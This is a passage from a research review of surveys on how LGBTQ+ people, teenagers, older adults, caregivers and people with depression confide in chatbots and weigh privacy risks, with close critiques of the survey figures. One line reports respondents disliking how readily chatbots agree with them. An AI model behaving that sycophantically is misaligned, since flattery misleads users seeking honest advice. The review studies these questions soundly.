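In August and September 2026, Hobbs and colleagues asked people about 15 situations in which they might turn to a chatbot, five each on mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships. The situations included coping with isolation and finding a doctor who understood one's gender or sexual health needs. Respondents said whether they had used a chatbot in each situation, or would consider it, and explained why.

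LGBTQ+ respondents reported less chatbot use than respondents who were neither LGBTQ+ nor transgender (19.8% versus 29.4%). Hobbs and colleagues describe these figures as the shares who had used a chatbot in at least one situation, but the comparison group had only 12 people, and no whole number out of 12 gives 29.4%. The percentages do match 178 of 900 answers (60 LGBTQ+ respondents times 15 situations) and 53 of 180 (12 other respondents times 15 situations). If that is what the percentages measure, LGBTQ+ respondents had used a chatbot in about three of the 15 situations on average, and the others in between four and five.

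The authors then estimated the gap with a Bayesian model, which starts from a cautious assumption about the gap's likely size and revises it using the answers. The model allows for some people using chatbots more than others in general. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true gap, provided the model is right.

| Situations | Gap in use, LGBTQ+ minus others (percentage points) | 95% credible interval | Probability that LGBTQ+ use is lower |
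|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | −8.5 | −18.6 to 0.5 | 96.7% |
| Relationships | −10.0 | −21.7 to −0.4 | 98.0% |
| Mental health | −10.0 | −22.8 to 2.1 | 94.5% |
| Gender and sexual health | −5.4 | −14.3 to 2.0 | 90.8% |

Only the interval for relationships excludes zero, and only narrowly. When the model includes US residence, the relationship gap shrinks to 8.5 points and its interval, −20.4 to 1.5, includes zero. Hobbs and colleagues tried two other ways of accounting for country, and the interval included zero each time.

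The main weakness is that the comparison group has only 12 people. If one of them had asked a chatbot for advice in 12 situations, that person would account for nearly a quarter of the group's total. Lower use among LGBTQ+ respondents is therefore likely, but the gap could be close to zero or about 20 points. A more precise estimate would require more respondents.

Even a well-established difference in chatbot use between groups would not measure concern about privacy, because LGBTQ+ respondents also avoided chatbots for other reasons. They preferred friends and family, doubted the accuracy of medical answers, disliked how readily chatbots agreed with them, or feared that relying on chatbots would dull their own thinking. Some used chatbots only because they could not afford a therapist. The questionnaire asked how comfortable people would feel mentioning their gender identity to a chatbot,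 but the statistical models cover only use, willingness and frequency, so the evidence on disclosing identity comes from the written answers.

### Transgender respondents

Attitudes differed much more sharply within the LGBTQ+ group. A third of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 72.5% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of everyone else. Five of the 21 transgender respondents felt very negative, as did five of the 60 LGBTQ+ respondents, so nearly all of the LGBTQ+ respondents who felt very negative were transgender.

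The 39-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the groups had only 21 and 40 people. A simple calculation gives a range of 15 to 64 points. Recruitment is a more serious problem. Hobbs and colleagues had too few transgender respondents after their first round, so they ran a second one open only to transgender people living in the United States. The second round added 20 respondents, while the first had included only eight Americans. As a result, nearly all the transgender respondents were American, while most of the comparison group lived elsewhere.

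Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oliver Haimson and colleagues that also found more negative attitudes to AI among transgender and non-binary people. Because that study was carried out within the United States, it suggests that nationality is not the whole explanation. The difference is probably real, but its size is unknown.

Transgender respondents did not clearly differ from other LGBTQ+ respondents in seeking advice from chatbots. They were about 2 points less likely to have used one in a given situation, with an interval from −10.3 to 6.2. Among people who used chatbots equally often, the gap was half a point. Someone may dislike chatbots and still ask one about hormones, particularly if few doctors nearby know the subject. One transgender man wanted a simple overview of a physical change caused by testosterone because websites contradicted each other.

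### A private confidant or a lasting record

In their written answers, LGBTQ+ respondents who found a chatbot private mostly compared it with people, who might judge, mock or criticise them. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary because she thought the people around her might be biased. A gay man had used Gemini to explore whether he could be happy with a family, while struggling with the expectation that marriage is between a man and a woman.

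Others worried about companies and the state, and four were reluctant to mention their LGBTQ+ identity at all. The man who feared that a government could use chatbots to track transgender people admitted that this might sound like a conspiracy theory, but wrote, "i try not to leave a record". Hobbs and colleagues quote no other answer about government tracking, so his shows how such a fear can make someone hold back, but not how many transgender people share it. In the British survey, by contrast, most people were barely concerned about the authorities reading chats.

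At least two respondents had mixed views. The man who feared a government record also praised chatbots for their privacy, and another respondent valued their anonymity but had general privacy concerns.

Users can reveal their identity without stating it. A question about the effects of testosterone, for example, strongly hints that the person asking is transgender. Seven of Malki and colleagues' respondents worried about this kind of inference, and one wrote that people "might not even realize" what their prompts reveal. Stating one's identity may bring little benefit, at least for general emotional support. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and Dhillon, 2026) found that doing so did not substantially change how complete or supportive the answers to 50 mental health questions were.

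Asking a chatbot for relationship advice usually involves sharing another person's secrets. One respondent felt that asking about communication or intimacy would violate the other person's consent. This matters especially for LGBTQ+ couples. For example, a woman who describes her girlfriend's fear of coming out also discloses her girlfriend's orientation. Three respondents said they would doubt a relationship if they found out their partner had asked AI for advice about it.

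*Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, published in 2024 by Zilin Ma and colleagues, is an interview study of LGBTQ+ people who used chatbots for mental health support. Participants found that chatbots could miss the nuances of their identity. The study also identified uses such as practising social situations, rehearsing queer relationships and finding books or films with characters like themselves. Hobbs and colleagues drew on it for all five of their relationship questions, which two years later produced the clearest sign of lower use among LGBTQ+ people. This lower use is consistent with the earlier findings because Ma and colleagues studied people who already used chatbots.

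In June 2026 the American LGBTQ+ advocacy organisation GLAAD published *Build for Everyone* (2026), a framework for AI developers with sections on data privacy, training models, building products and moderating content. GLAAD sees potential benefits for LGBTQ+ people as well as harms. According to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026), the privacy risks and other problems GLAAD describes also affect other minorities and groups in political disfavour. The man who avoided leaving a record had the same worry, that a harmless disclosure might become dangerous if the political climate changed. The framework is an advocacy document, so it is better evidence of what LGBTQ+ organisations worry about than of what most LGBTQ+ users think.

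### Closeted people on dating apps

Neither Malki and colleagues nor Gumusel and colleagues asked LGBTQ+ respondents how many people knew about their identity. A study of dating apps, an older technology, suggests that this number may matter more than whether someone is LGBTQ+. In *Exploring the Privacy Experiences of Closeted Users of Online Dating Services* (2024), Bouma-Sims, Kumar and Cranor surveyed 114 American adults who used dating apps and hid their LGBTQ+ identity from some or all of their friends or family, and interviewed nine of them. More than half of the respondents came through advertisements on Grindr, a dating app used mainly by men who have sex with men, so young men were overrepresented.

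In that survey, 71% did not want people they knew in real life to see their profile. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much their parents, siblings, colleagues and others knew about their orientation, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an openness score. The less open people were, the more they wanted to avoid being seen by someone they knew, with a moderate correlation of −0.45. This pattern is more convincing than the small differences between LGBTQ+ and heterosexual chatbot users, because it compares people by how closeted they are, which is what puts them at risk.

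Concern about companies was at least as common. About 80% objected to dating apps using their profiles to personalise advertisements, and the same share objected to other websites buying anonymous information from the apps. This concern is probably not specific to closeted people, since Bouma-Sims and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Tinder users in general were also more concerned about institutional than social privacy. Closeted people seem to differ in their stronger fear of being recognised, as another study found that general users had mixed feelings about coming across acquaintances on the apps, including some positive ones.

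About 35% of respondents said that someone or something had violated their privacy on a dating app, and eight described extortion or threats to out them. One man's co-worker found his profile and questioned him about it in public. Another respondent used to delete Tinder before seeing family, because a notification that a man had sent a message could be enough to out them. Chatbots don't show a user's profile to strangers nearby, so a co-worker is much less likely to find out by chance. The risk at home is more similar, because a relative may see the screen, the chat history or a notification. An alert that a company sends to a parent could also out a teenager.

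About 83% of these dating app users were honest about their orientation in their profiles, and 84% limited the other information they gave. Only 39% used their first name, and some cropped their faces out of photographs. These precautions made it harder for others to connect their sexuality with them.

The same approach works less well with a chatbot. Some British respondents replaced names with placeholders or described their situation in vaguer terms, but some of them then found the answers too generic to be useful. Most of the popular services also require an email address to open an account, and few of the British respondents had signed up with an anonymous address or a pseudonym, so the account may include a user's name even if they never type it in a conversation.

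## National surveys of teenagers, parents, older adults and caregivers

Since 2025, several American organisations have surveyed national samples of children, parents, older adults and caregivers. Most recruited households at random and weighted the answers so that respondents matched the population. Their results are much better evidence of how many people take personal matters to AI than small surveys of mostly young, well-educated adults, which leave out children and cannot show how common attitudes are in a whole country. The national surveys contain far less about privacy, and some of their privacy findings look different when read alongside the questions asked.

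### What teenagers tell AI companions

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025 for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology. Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions, so it has a stake in the findings, but the research organisation NORC collected the data. About two thirds of the respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, and the other 341 came from an opt-in panel. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points.

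Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Both figures depend on the survey's broad definition, which described companions as "like digital friends or characters", gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and included ChatGPT or Claude if someone used it as a companion. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. Robb and Mann accept that some respondents may have included ordinary homework help anyway, and answers to another question suggest that many did. Only 33% of teenagers used companions socially, such as for conversation practice, role-play or friendship, while 46% regarded them as a tool or program.

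Some questions went to all 1,060 teenagers and others only to the 758 who had used a companion, so the percentages have different bases.

| Answer | Who answered | Share of those who answered | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted a companion's information or advice "quite a bit" or "completely" | All 1,060 | 23% | 23% |
| Used companions for emotional or mental health support | All 1,060 | 12% | 12% |
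| Had taken something important or serious to a companion instead of a person | 758 users | 33% | About 24% |
| Had shared personal or private information with a companion | 758 users | 24% | About 17% |
| Used companions because they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family | 758 users | 12% | About 9% |

Common Sense Media's web page for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) incorrectly states that a third of teens have chosen AI companions over people for serious conversations. The correct figure is a third of companion users, or about a quarter of teenagers, and half of those users had done so only once or twice.

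The question about personal information gave a real name, a location and secrets as examples, so a girl who typed her first name counts the same as one who described her parents' divorce. Although 33% of users said they had taken something serious to a companion, only 24% said they had shared anything personal or private. Even allowing for those who skipped the question, at least 7% of users must have reported the first and denied the second. Some of them may have asked about something that revealed little, such as choosing a college. Others probably don't think of talking through a problem as sharing private information, in which case 24% is too low.

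Among teenagers aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted an AI companion's advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Robb and Mann call this difference significant, but a rough calculation from the survey's margin of error puts it anywhere between zero and about 14 points. Common Sense Media's press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) attributes the gap to younger teenagers' weaker AI literacy, which the survey did not measure.

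The question also concerned advice, so it doesn't show whether younger teenagers trust the companies with their secrets. An earlier Common Sense Media survey, which the release cites, came closer to measuring this. More than six in ten teenagers said major technology companies could not be trusted to put their mental health, safety and well-being first. Robb and Mann think teenagers who shared personal details were probably unaware of the broad rights companies claim over those details, but they report no question that tested this.

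### How many young people confide in AI

Estimates of how many young people turn to AI for support range from about one in eight to nearly two in three. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers, each paired with a parent. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, of whom 1,032 used AI. *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026) summarises a nationally representative survey of people aged 12 to 21. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group.

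| Survey | Respondents | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | All teenagers, 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support from a companion | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | All teenagers, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice*, 2025 | Everyone aged 12–21 | Mental health advice from a chatbot | 19.2% |
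| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | AI users, 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| JED Foundation, 2026 | Students, 9–17 | Companionship, or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, as well as schoolwork | Nearly two thirds |

The two 12% figures agree because the researchers asked the same age group nearly the same question. The 37% comes from a broader question. Common Sense Media asked how often children used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems, and counted even those who did so less than once a month. Its definition of AI also included the summaries above search results, so a boy who once typed a question about a quarrel into Google might count. Only 13% of AI users had such discussions at least weekly. JED's figure combines so many moods and purposes that it could include a student who asked ChatGPT whether a bad chemistry test would ruin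 his grades.

The best estimate for 2025 is that about one American teenager in eight used AI for what they would call emotional support. Many more had mentioned a personal problem to it at some point. Use seems to be growing, since 19.2% sought mental health advice from AI in 2025, compared with 13.1% in the earlier survey.

A third kind of question covers both respondents and people they know. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, asked high school students whether they *or someone they know* had used AI for companionship, and 42% said yes, according to Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025). Many students may know the same user, so the figure can't be used to estimate the number of users.

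Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, and 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For questions about their health or body, 12% of children chose a chatbot first, as did 27% of those who used AI every day. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10.

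*1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, a MindSite News article, describes a similar pattern in a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health. The heaviest users included young people who had been bullied, felt put down by their parents or had experienced violence at home. Both surveys suggest that the minority who rely on AI most includes children with good reason to keep their conversations from the adults they live with, but neither shows whether AI helped or harmed these heavy users.

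### What parents know

Parents report less chatbot use by their teenagers than teenagers report themselves, mainly because many parents are unsure. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did. Another 28% of parents did not know, and only 18% said their teenager did not use them.

Parents mostly approve of teenagers using chatbots to find information (79%) and do schoolwork (58%), but only 18% would accept their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one, and 58% would not. Black parents were more accepting (27%) than Hispanic (18%) or White parents (17%). Black teenagers were also the most likely to have sought such support, at 21%, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. Still, most teenagers who confide in a chatbot have a fair chance of a parent objecting.

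That may be one reason why 63.3% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots in 2025 had not discussed doing so with anyone. They may also have thought it too trivial or embarrassing to bring up. Common Sense Media found similar reticence about bad experiences. Of the children who had been shown something by a chatbot that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, 33% had told a trusted adult the last time it happened and 53% had not.

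Pew surveyed a parent of each teenager, so its researchers could study social privacy by checking whether the parents of the 12% who sought emotional support from chatbots know that their child uses them at all. The published report compares only the totals for teenagers and parents.

### Devices, ages and training data

The device a child uses for AI affects who can see what they type. Among the AI users in Common Sense Media's survey, 78% used their own phone, computer or tablet, 44% used a school device and 26% used a shared family device. Those aged 9 to 12 were less likely to use AI on their own device (64%) and more likely to use it on a shared one (37%). If a child asks about puberty on a school laptop, the school may be monitoring it, and if they ask on the family tablet, a brother or sister may find the question in the history. The survey does not show whether children raise different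 topics on different devices.

Many of these children are below the minimum age of the products they use, which is 13 for most popular chatbots. In a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children, 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). Unless a company detects a child's real age, it will treat the child's conversations like a teenager's or an adult's.

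In the main national figure on children's knowledge of what happens to their conversations afterwards, 71% correctly said it was true that chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI. Only 24% were sure, and the other 46% chose "probably true" (the two add up to 71% before rounding).

The result may also overstate what the children know. Common Sense Media reports three such statements, and this was the only true one. Forty-two percent wrongly agreed that AI can tell true things from false ones, and 40% that it is responsible for what it says. Children who tend to agree with survey statements would have got the training question right without knowing anything about it.

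None of the three statements covered deletion, memory or human reviewers. People can also know that a company may train on their conversations without knowing how to prevent it, as fewer than a third of the British adults knew that they could opt out.

### LGBTQ+ teenagers

Pew breaks its results down by gender, race and household income, and Common Sense Media uses much the same categories plus age. Neither compares LGBTQ+ teenagers with others in its main results. The best available figures come from The Trevor Project, an American organisation that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people.

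In November 2026, The Trevor Project published results from two samples of LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24. In its 2025 national survey, 76% of more than 16,000 respondents had used AI tools. In Project SPARK, a study that has followed 1,689 young people since 2023, 40% of participants had used a chatbot for mental health support.

That 40% is about twice the 19.2% in the survey of everyone aged 12 to 21, and more than three times the 12% of Pew's teenagers. The difference is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it by an unknown amount. The Trevor Project included people up to age 24 and asked whether they had ever used a chatbot this way, whereas the 19.2% covers a single year. Project SPARK's participants also had high levels of distress, and 38% had considered suicide when they joined. A fair comparison would need heterosexual young people with similar levels of distress.

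The result also seems to conflict with Hobbs and colleagues' survey, in which LGBTQ+ adults used chatbots for personal advice somewhat less than others did, but the two can both be right. Teenagers and students have less money and less freedom to find a therapist on their own, and 44% of the LGBTQ+ young people who wanted mental health care in the past year could not get it. Adults who are out and have supportive people around them have more alternatives.

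Neither of The Trevor Project's two figures concerns privacy. *Hand in Hand*, CDT's report on AI in schools (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), covers privacy issues related to transgender and immigrant students, but in the context of school practices. There appears to be no national figure for what LGBTQ+ teenagers withhold from chatbots or who they fear might read what they write. The surveys show that many of them ask chatbots for support, so a leak would affect many people, but they don't show how many teenagers have thought about that risk.

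### Four imagined products for older adults

Wrigley (2026), in *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector*, presents two surveys commissioned in March 2026 by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit. "AgeTech" means technology for ageing and care. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans aged 55 or over (average age 68) and 1,005 caregivers, or care partners. The definition of caregiver was broad and could include someone who only helped a 56-year-old parent set up new devices.

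Each respondent read short descriptions of two hypothetical products, which YouGov chose at random from a set of four. All four would give a caregiver some view into the older person's life.

| Product | What it does | What a caregiver can do | Older adults comfortable using it | Caregivers comfortable using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Pill | Sorts and dispenses medicines | Get alerts about missed or late doses | 45.0% | 53.6% |
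| Pocket Pal | Finds savings using prescriptions, shopping habits and location | Manage the prescription list and review savings | 31.6% | 45.5% |
| FinWisdom | Uses AI to handle budgets, bills and investments | Get alerts about unusual spending and reports on finances | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| AffectionConnection | Provides an AI companion, "Alfie", for conversation, reminders and health check-ins | Set routines and look in through a camera on the television | 28.5% | 43.9% |

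Wrigley concludes that older adults reject surveillance, that the camera was the main reason they disliked the AI companion, and that a product's design matters more than its category. The first two conclusions are plausible, and comments about how "creepy" the companion was support them, but the comfort ratings alone do not. Among older adults, only the pill dispenser's rating clearly differs from the rest. About 500 people in each group rated each product, so the differences of two or three points between the other three could easily be due to chance. FinWisdom, which has no camera, was rated about as low as the companion.

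This survey cannot support the claim about design and category, because each category had only one design. To separate their effects, YouGov would have needed to show some people the companion with a camera and others the same companion without one.

The pill dispenser led even though it reveals something about a person's health by alerting a caregiver every time they forget a dose. Contextual integrity offers one explanation. Information about a missed dose goes to someone who can act on it and reveals little else, whereas a living-room camera shows visitors, quarrels and what a person is wearing. An equally good explanation is that a pill dispenser is simple and obviously useful.

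### Where caregivers and older adults part

Caregivers were more comfortable than older adults with every product. The gap was 15.5 points for the AI companion, 13.8 for Pocket Pal, 8.6 for the pill dispenser and 6.9 for FinWisdom. Wrigley says caregivers see the products as help with their workload, while older adults see them as surveillance. Wrigley also finds that the gap is widest for products with monitoring features such as cameras.

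Pocket Pal and FinWisdom do not fit this pattern neatly. Pocket Pal has no camera, but its gap is nearly as wide as the companion's. FinWisdom sends caregivers alerts and reports about another person's money, but it has the narrowest gap because caregivers did not much like it either.

The two groups also answered different questions. Older adults rated the statement "I would feel comfortable using this technology", and caregivers rated the same statement with "as a caregiver" added. For the AI companion, older adults were imagining being watched through its camera, while caregivers were imagining using it to watch someone else. A difference in comfort is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't mean that caregivers would want such a camera in their own living rooms or think their parents would accept one.

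Both questionnaires included the same statement, "This technology respects the privacy of older adults." Comparing the two groups' answers would have shown directly whether they disagree about privacy, but Wrigley reports only that roughly half of all respondents could not tell whether the statement was true. The question closest to social privacy asked older adults whether they would trust their own caregiver to use the caregiver features acceptably. The published results don't include their answers.

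Most parents object when a teenager confides in a chatbot, which usually keeps information from the parents, while caregivers are relatively comfortable with products that show them more. In both cases, relatives prefer the option that lets them see more. The surveys were not designed to test this, and concern for the other person's safety would produce the same answers.

### Which privacy terms change the answer

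The surveys did not vary the privacy terms, so they cannot show which ones matter. Every respondent who saw the AI companion read the same description, which did not mention whether the company would store Alfie's conversations or the camera's pictures, or whether the older person could switch the camera off. The description of the savings app, Pocket Pal, stated that its features "collect and analyze the users' personal data". Respondents therefore had more reason to think about data with the savings app than with the companion, which would probably collect more intimate information.

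The nearest substitute is a comparison of people by what they thought of a product's privacy. Wrigley found that if insurance would pay, interest rose by 0.68 points among people who trusted the product to respect privacy, by 0.56 among those who were unsure and by 0.30 among those who distrusted it. The increase among the unsure was about four fifths of that among the trusting, which suggests that money sways them almost as much. The figures therefore don't support Wrigley's conclusion that insurance makes a meaningful difference only for people who already trust the product.

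Wrigley also argues that not knowing whether a product respects privacy discourages people nearly as much as distrusting it. This may be right, but the evidence is a correlation. Indifference could cause the uncertainty, because people who have no interest in a product have little reason to form an opinion about its privacy. It is also unclear who counts as unsure. The report describes a six-point scale with a separate "Unsure" option, but the printed questionnaire shows five options, with "Neither agree nor disagree" in the middle and none labelled "Unsure".

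Other characteristics predicted acceptance more clearly than privacy terms could. People who owned more devices or had heard of technology for ageing were more accepting in both groups. Gender, income and education made no significant difference. Acceptance fell most between ages 55–59 and 60–64, stayed level through the late sixties and seventies, and fell again from 80. Grouping everyone over 55 as "older adults" hides both drops.

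### Passwords and consent

In the report, about 69% of older adults said they shared no logins with their helpers, but 65% of caregivers said they held at least some of the older person's logins, and 20% held all of them. Wrigley calls this the "Password Paradox" and suggests that older people may present themselves as independent while a caregiver has access to their accounts.

YouGov's findings from older adults and caregivers are consistent if the two samples describe different people, such as a 58-year-old who shares no passwords and an 85-year-old whose daughter has all of them. YouGov did not pair older adults with their own caregivers, as Pew paired teenagers with their parents. The older sample represents Americans aged 55 or over in general, many of whom are working, healthy and in no need of help, while the caregivers were describing people who receive help.

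Wrigley states that about 79% of older adults reject the idea of a caregiver consenting on their behalf, but the questionnaire has no question about that idea. Respondents were asked whether a helper or caregiver *had ever* consented on their behalf to a company collecting data, so the 79% are most likely those who answered no. Some of them may be wrong, since a relative who sets up a tablet often taps "agree" without mentioning it.

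Wrigley also reports that, according to 74.6% of caregivers, older adults never ask to reverse the decision once monitoring is in place, and says this likely means they have permanently lost control of their data. Caregivers were asked whether, to their knowledge, the older person had ever wanted to withdraw consent to data sharing on a device or app. They could have answered "no" because the older person was content, had never shared any data, or had never mentioned the matter.

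Two thirds of caregivers have at least some of the logins of a person they help. A caregiver with the login to a chatbot account could read everything in its history. An older woman who asks a chatbot about memory lapses before she is ready to tell her family may therefore have less social privacy than she thinks.

### How the two age groups compare with other adults

Very few survey questions are the same across age groups. Pew found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots in autumn 2025. In Wrigley's survey six months later, about 42% of people aged 55 or over had used one for support, advice or tasks, most commonly ChatGPT (24.8%) and Gemini (23.7%). The share was lower among caregivers, at 31%, but they were asked about use in their role as a caregiver, so this doesn't mean that they use chatbots less than the people they help.

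Teenagers resemble adults in their views of AI's abilities and effects. McClain and colleagues note that both groups expect AI to do worse than people at a range of tasks, and that boys are more optimistic than girls about its effects, just as men are more optimistic than women. On privacy, however, no national survey covered here used the same question for teenagers, older people and everyone in between.

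The smaller surveys of adults can be compared only loosely. American adults had little confidence that chatbots handle data securely, while half of American teenagers had little or no trust in AI companions' advice, which is a different concern. Older British users withheld more but knew less about some of the risks, which would fit with people over 55 often being unable to judge a product's privacy. However, the half of Wrigley's respondents who could not tell included caregivers of all ages, so uncertainty about privacy is not limited to older people.

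### Answers about imagined products and answers given near a parent

People who rate an imaginary product have not lived with it, paid for it or seen it go wrong. Given the attitude–behaviour gap, an older man who rejects a camera in a survey might accept one after a fall, and a woman who accepts one might cover it with a cloth within a week. The ratings are better suited to comparing products than to predicting how many people would use them. They also don't measure what people would tell Alfie, which is a separate matter from whether they would let it into the house.

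Pew and Common Sense Media both reached teenagers through a parent, who had to agree to the survey, so the results leave out parents who refused and their children. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, the parent received the link by email and could hand the device straight to the child. Some of the teenagers who took part may have had a parent in the room while they answered questions about their feelings.

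A lack of privacy during a survey probably affects the most sensitive answers most. The boys in Turner, Ku and colleagues' experiment admitted far more when they could answer more privately on a computer. A teenager who is not out has good reason to deny ever discussing personal problems with a chatbot if their mother is holding the phone. Surveys may therefore underestimate how many teenagers confide in AI, especially among those with the most to hide.

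YouGov surveyed older adults online, and more than 90% of those who responded used a smartphone. People who are offline, or whose memory or eyesight makes a web survey difficult, were the least likely to answer. They are also the most likely to have a relative managing their devices.

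## Surveys and interviews of people with mental health conditions

The national surveys rarely included questions about diagnoses, so most of the evidence on people with mental health conditions comes from studies that recruited either people with a diagnosis or people who talk to chatbots about their mental health. Many people in the second group have never had a diagnosis.

### How many people use chatbots for their condition

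*Large Language Models (LLMs) as mental health coaches* (Czaplicki, Rentzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, a representative German online survey of 2,500 people aged 16 to 39 carried out in March 2026. Of these, 537 said that a professional had at some point diagnosed them with depression, and 185 of the 537, about one in three, had used a chatbot to deal with their depression in the previous 30 days.

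Published accounts of the survey also give a figure of 56% but disagree about what it means. Czaplicki and colleagues say that 56% of people with a diagnosis had recently used chatbots for mental health purposes, and that 35% "of those" had done so for their depression. That would be about 105 people, not 185, so the 35% must refer to everyone with a diagnosis. *One in three younger people with depression uses AI*, an English summary from the European Alliance Against Depression, says that 56% discuss their condition with a chatbot, which contradicts its own title. Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe's *Jeder dritte jüngere Mensch mit Depression nutzt KI als Psycho-Coach* (2026), the press release from the foundation behind the survey, gives 56% as the share whose main motive was simply to talk to someone. The number of users supports only the one-in-three figure.

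Many people who have never been diagnosed with depression also confide in chatbots. In the whole sample, 65% (about 1,625 people) had at some time talked to a chatbot about their own psychological problems as they might to a trusted friend or a therapist. Only 537 people in the sample had ever received a depression diagnosis, so at least two thirds of those who had confided in a chatbot had never received one. Some of them may have had another condition, such as an anxiety disorder.

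The German figures cannot show whether a diagnosis makes people more likely to confide in a chatbot, because one covers depression in the past month and the other covers any psychological problem at any time. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues) cites a better comparison, an American survey of about 1,800 adults in which those who used chatbots for mental health were more likely than others to report a diagnosis. It also cites surveys of people with past or present conditions, in which 38% of 771 Dutch adults and 49% of 499 Americans had used chatbots for mental health. Figures for older people may be lower. A September 2025 survey by Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe found that 17% of Germans aged 18 to 69 with depression used AI to find information, though that is a narrower use than talking about one's problems.

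### Anonymity, and what therapists don't hear

Besides wanting to talk, Germans with depression used chatbots to try to get their illness under control by themselves (46%), get encouragement (41%) or look up treatments (40%). The press release does not list anonymity among the reasons or show whether respondents could choose it. Of the users with depression, 85% found the conversations helpful, but 53% reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide afterwards. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused these thoughts, which are also a symptom of depression.

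Between October 2025 and March 2026, Bernaerts and colleagues asked two groups of Belgians who had used chatbots for mental health support about anonymity. They surveyed 73 first-year psychology students and 276 members of the public recruited through social media, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures. Respondents could choose several reasons.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Students | General public |
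|---|---|---|
| Always available | 63.0% | 70.3% |
| Easier to talk to than a real person | 46.6% | 38.0% |
| Anonymity | 32.9% | 25.7% |
| Offers good support | 24.7% | 51.8% |
| Free or cheaper than professional help | 19.2% | 33.0% |

The word "anonymity" doesn't specify whom people want to be anonymous to. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot in both groups, and users signed in to an account are not anonymous to the company. Respondents may have been thinking of friends, family or a therapist, in which case they were choosing social privacy.

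Many respondents had not told their therapist that they used chatbots. This was true of 64% of the 111 members of the public who were in treatment and 88% of those whose treatment had ended, though some in the second group may have started using chatbots only after their last session. Among students, 35 of 42 had not told a therapist, but this figure combines current and past treatment, so some of them may also have started after treatment ended.

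### Who took part in the interviews

Four interview studies examine in more detail what people tell chatbots and what they hold back. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans in August and September 2024 who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used one at least weekly, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues asked 17 Americans with depression to try Zenny, a chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *A Conditional Companion* interviewed 20 people in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder.

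| Study | Participants | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Czaplicki and colleagues | 537 in Germany | A professional diagnosis of depression at some point in their lives, by their own report |
| Yoo and colleagues | 17 in the US | A clinician's diagnosis of major depressive disorder, by their own report |
| *A Conditional Companion* | 20 in the UK | A diagnosis, by their own report, and past experience of therapy |
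| Bernaerts and colleagues | 349 in Belgium | Use of a chatbot for mental health support |
| Kwesi and colleagues | 21 in the US | Use of a chatbot for mental health support |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 18 in the US | Use of a chatbot for emotional support |

The last three samples mix people with and without a diagnosis. Kwesi and colleagues asked volunteers about past diagnoses during screening but do not report results by diagnosis. One participant thought his everyday troubles did not call for a therapist, and another needed a counsellor but could not afford one, so either may have had no diagnosis.

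*Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, a 2025 study with 159 survey respondents and 17 interviewees, included people with any level of social anxiety, from mild discomfort to severe symptoms, as well as people who were simply interested in using chatbots for social anxiety support. Its trust score combines confidence that a chatbot gives accurate information with confidence that it protects personal data. The average score therefore can't show whether people with severe social anxiety trust a chatbot to protect their personal data.

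### The belief that health-privacy law applies

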